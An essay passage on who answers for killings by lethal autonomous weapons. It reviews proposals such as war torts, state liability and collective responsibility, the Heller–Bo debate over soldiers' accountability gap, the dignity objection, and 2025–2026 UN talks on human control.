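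*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) focuses on compensation rather than punishment. Autonomous weapons might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be criminally liable. Crootof proposes treating serious violations of the laws of war as "war torts" for which states are responsible, much like strict liability for companies. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians, which would cover the minibus even if the army had broken no rule.

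Space law offers a precedent. A 1972 treaty makes a state that launches a spacecraft liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A similar system for weapons would need a body to hear claims and states willing to accept liability. It might also deter states only weakly. Under the *Vincennes* settlement, families received at most $300,000 per victim. At that rate, the eight deaths would cost $2.4 million, less than a single modern Patriot interceptor missile.

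Other proposals place responsibility on groups. The philosopher Niël Conradie (2023), in *Autonomous Military Systems*, argues that autonomous weapons operate as part of larger military collectives, which can be responsible when no member is. The burdens of that responsibility then have to be divided among the members. A drone unit might owe the family's relatives an investigation and an apology, and have to retrain its staff, even if no member deserved prison.

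*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from the view that people should be able to demand that other people answer for killings. It proposes "imputed accountability" for cases where investigators can't establish what an individual did and political accountability also fails. This would give relatives of those killed someone to question. But it has the same weakness as Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, because giving someone a duty to answer does not make them deserve punishment.

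### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft's targeting system had directed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a description of their target and chose the hospital. Later the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none of them, because it concluded that they had not meant to attack a hospital.

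Cases like this support Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, who argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Heller points out that soldiers are not war criminals either if they attack a vehicle they genuinely believe is an enemy tank, or fire a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. In his view, an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap soldiers already leave. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

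Suppose soldiers would wrongly attack 100 civilian vehicles, five of them deliberately, and autonomous weapons would wrongly attack 40, all by mistake. Replacing the soldiers with the weapons would reduce the number of attacks for which nobody is criminally liable from 95 to 40. Those attacks would make up 100% of the total instead of 95%, but only because the five deliberate crimes would no longer happen, and that would be a strange reason to prefer the soldiers.

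However, this comparison covers only criminal liability. The Kunduz crew could tell investigators what they saw and why they fired, and their superiors could discipline them. A drone's records might reveal more about its error than a pilot's memory would, but only if the army keeps them and lets outsiders examine them.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo agrees that soldiers have serious limitations and that current law leaves a gap. She doubts that anyone can measure whether autonomous weapons would narrow it. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, states have not agreed what error rate is tolerable, and a weapon's accuracy on test data may not hold in a new battle. She also argues that the law requires judgements about context that go beyond recognising objects, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

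Bo also objects to the comparison because armies mostly combine people and machines. She cites a report by +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the target was a civilian, calling the mistake purely human or purely mechanical would hide how the person and the machine each contributed. People and machines both contributed at Kunduz too, although the technology was older.

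Bo then disputes that the gap is inevitable. She argues that it exists partly because criminal law concentrates on intended harm and governments lack the will to investigate other harm. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved thinks someone else is responsible, with the analyst blaming pressure from the commander and the commander blaming the intelligence. Bo expects courts to look more at failures to supervise and at which risks people could foresee, and asks whether programmers and the officials who review new weapons could also be liable. She warns against simply blaming the nearest operator, and concedes that an opaque system may make causation impossible to prove.

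Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defends the comparison but doesn't return to the accountability gap. He says his claim is a prediction that could be wrong. He thinks machines may outperform soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat. He also says that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He accepts Bo's worry that people trust machines too much, but notes that people also ignore good advice, as the Kunduz crew did.

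Heller argues that most of the law depends on visible facts that a machine could learn to recognise, such as whether a soldier has raised his hands. Bo gives the example of mistaking a pickup for a tank, and telling them apart seems to Heller to be exactly this kind of task. His argument is weaker for proportionality, which requires someone to weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage.

Heller's and Bo's positions on accountability are more compatible than they look. Heller gives a good reason not to reject a safer weapon over an accountability gap that also exists when soldiers kill, and Bo gives a good reason to narrow that gap for both weapons and soldiers. Heller's test also needs a forum outside the state, because if a state keeps its test results secret, no one else can judge whether it has met its burden of proof.

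### The dignity argument

Some people would object to the drone even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do and someone answered fully for each one. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called such killing "death by algorithm". In his view, a machine that kills people because sensor readings match a profile treats them as objects, since no human has considered whether they must die. The objection applies to civilians and also to enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill.

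Schwarz and Renic (2025) similarly stress in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that machines have no conception of the value of life. They ask whether programming a system in advance can involve the same moral judgement as deciding to kill someone in the moment.

But a gunner who shells a trench may never see the people inside it, and a soldier who does see his victim may kill him out of hatred. If dignity requires someone to consider each person before killing them, it rules out much of ordinary warfare. A defender could reply that the gunner judges that this trench should be shelled now, while the officer who launched the drone left the time and target open. That difference is one of degree, since a drone that searches one trench for ten minutes is closer to artillery than one that patrols a province for a month.

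Heller's main objection is that it is wrong to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians. In the example where human soldiers wrongly attack 100 vehicles and machines wrongly attack 40, insisting on soldiers would mean 60 more wrongful attacks. Someone who puts dignity first has to explain why those victims should suffer that harm. One way to limit the harm is to ban only weapons that target people. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for such a ban, which would still allow machines that intercept missiles. Weapons aimed at tanks are harder to classify, because tanks have crews.

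The dignity argument is the best reason to treat killing differently from refusing benefits. But like Susienka's argument about moral weight, it doesn't show that accountability requires a human decision-maker.

### What governments have agreed

On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes this to opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel. In March, ThePrint had reported that the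 United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient, while other countries wanted new rules to close accountability gaps.

The talks can build on a report that a group of government experts adopted in September. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough but finds this definition unclear for networks of sensors and weapons, in which a different combination may carry out each attack. That could make it hard to know in advance whose equipment the rules cover.

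An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what the experts were considering on accountability:

| Who | What the December 2025 draft asks |
|---|---|
| States, warring parties and individuals | They remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. |
| States | They must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. |
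| States | They must have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations. |
| States | They should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting a weapon's targets, area and duration. |

This draft did not require a person to approve each target. The officer with the drone could satisfy much of it by setting the square, a time limit and a way to switch the drone off. The investigations it required were internal, so the family's relatives had no forum of their own. It required individual accountability but did not specify who should be held accountable when everyone had acted reasonably.

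Campaigners wanted more. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, argued in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Without that requirement, an officer might have to answer for an attack they could not explain. Human Rights Watch later judged, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the September report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, was more critical, reporting that the experts had defined the weapons but weakened the language on controlling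 them.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Bessent's description doesn't specify whether a human must approve each attack, or whether the officer who chose the drone's ten-kilometre square would count as involved.
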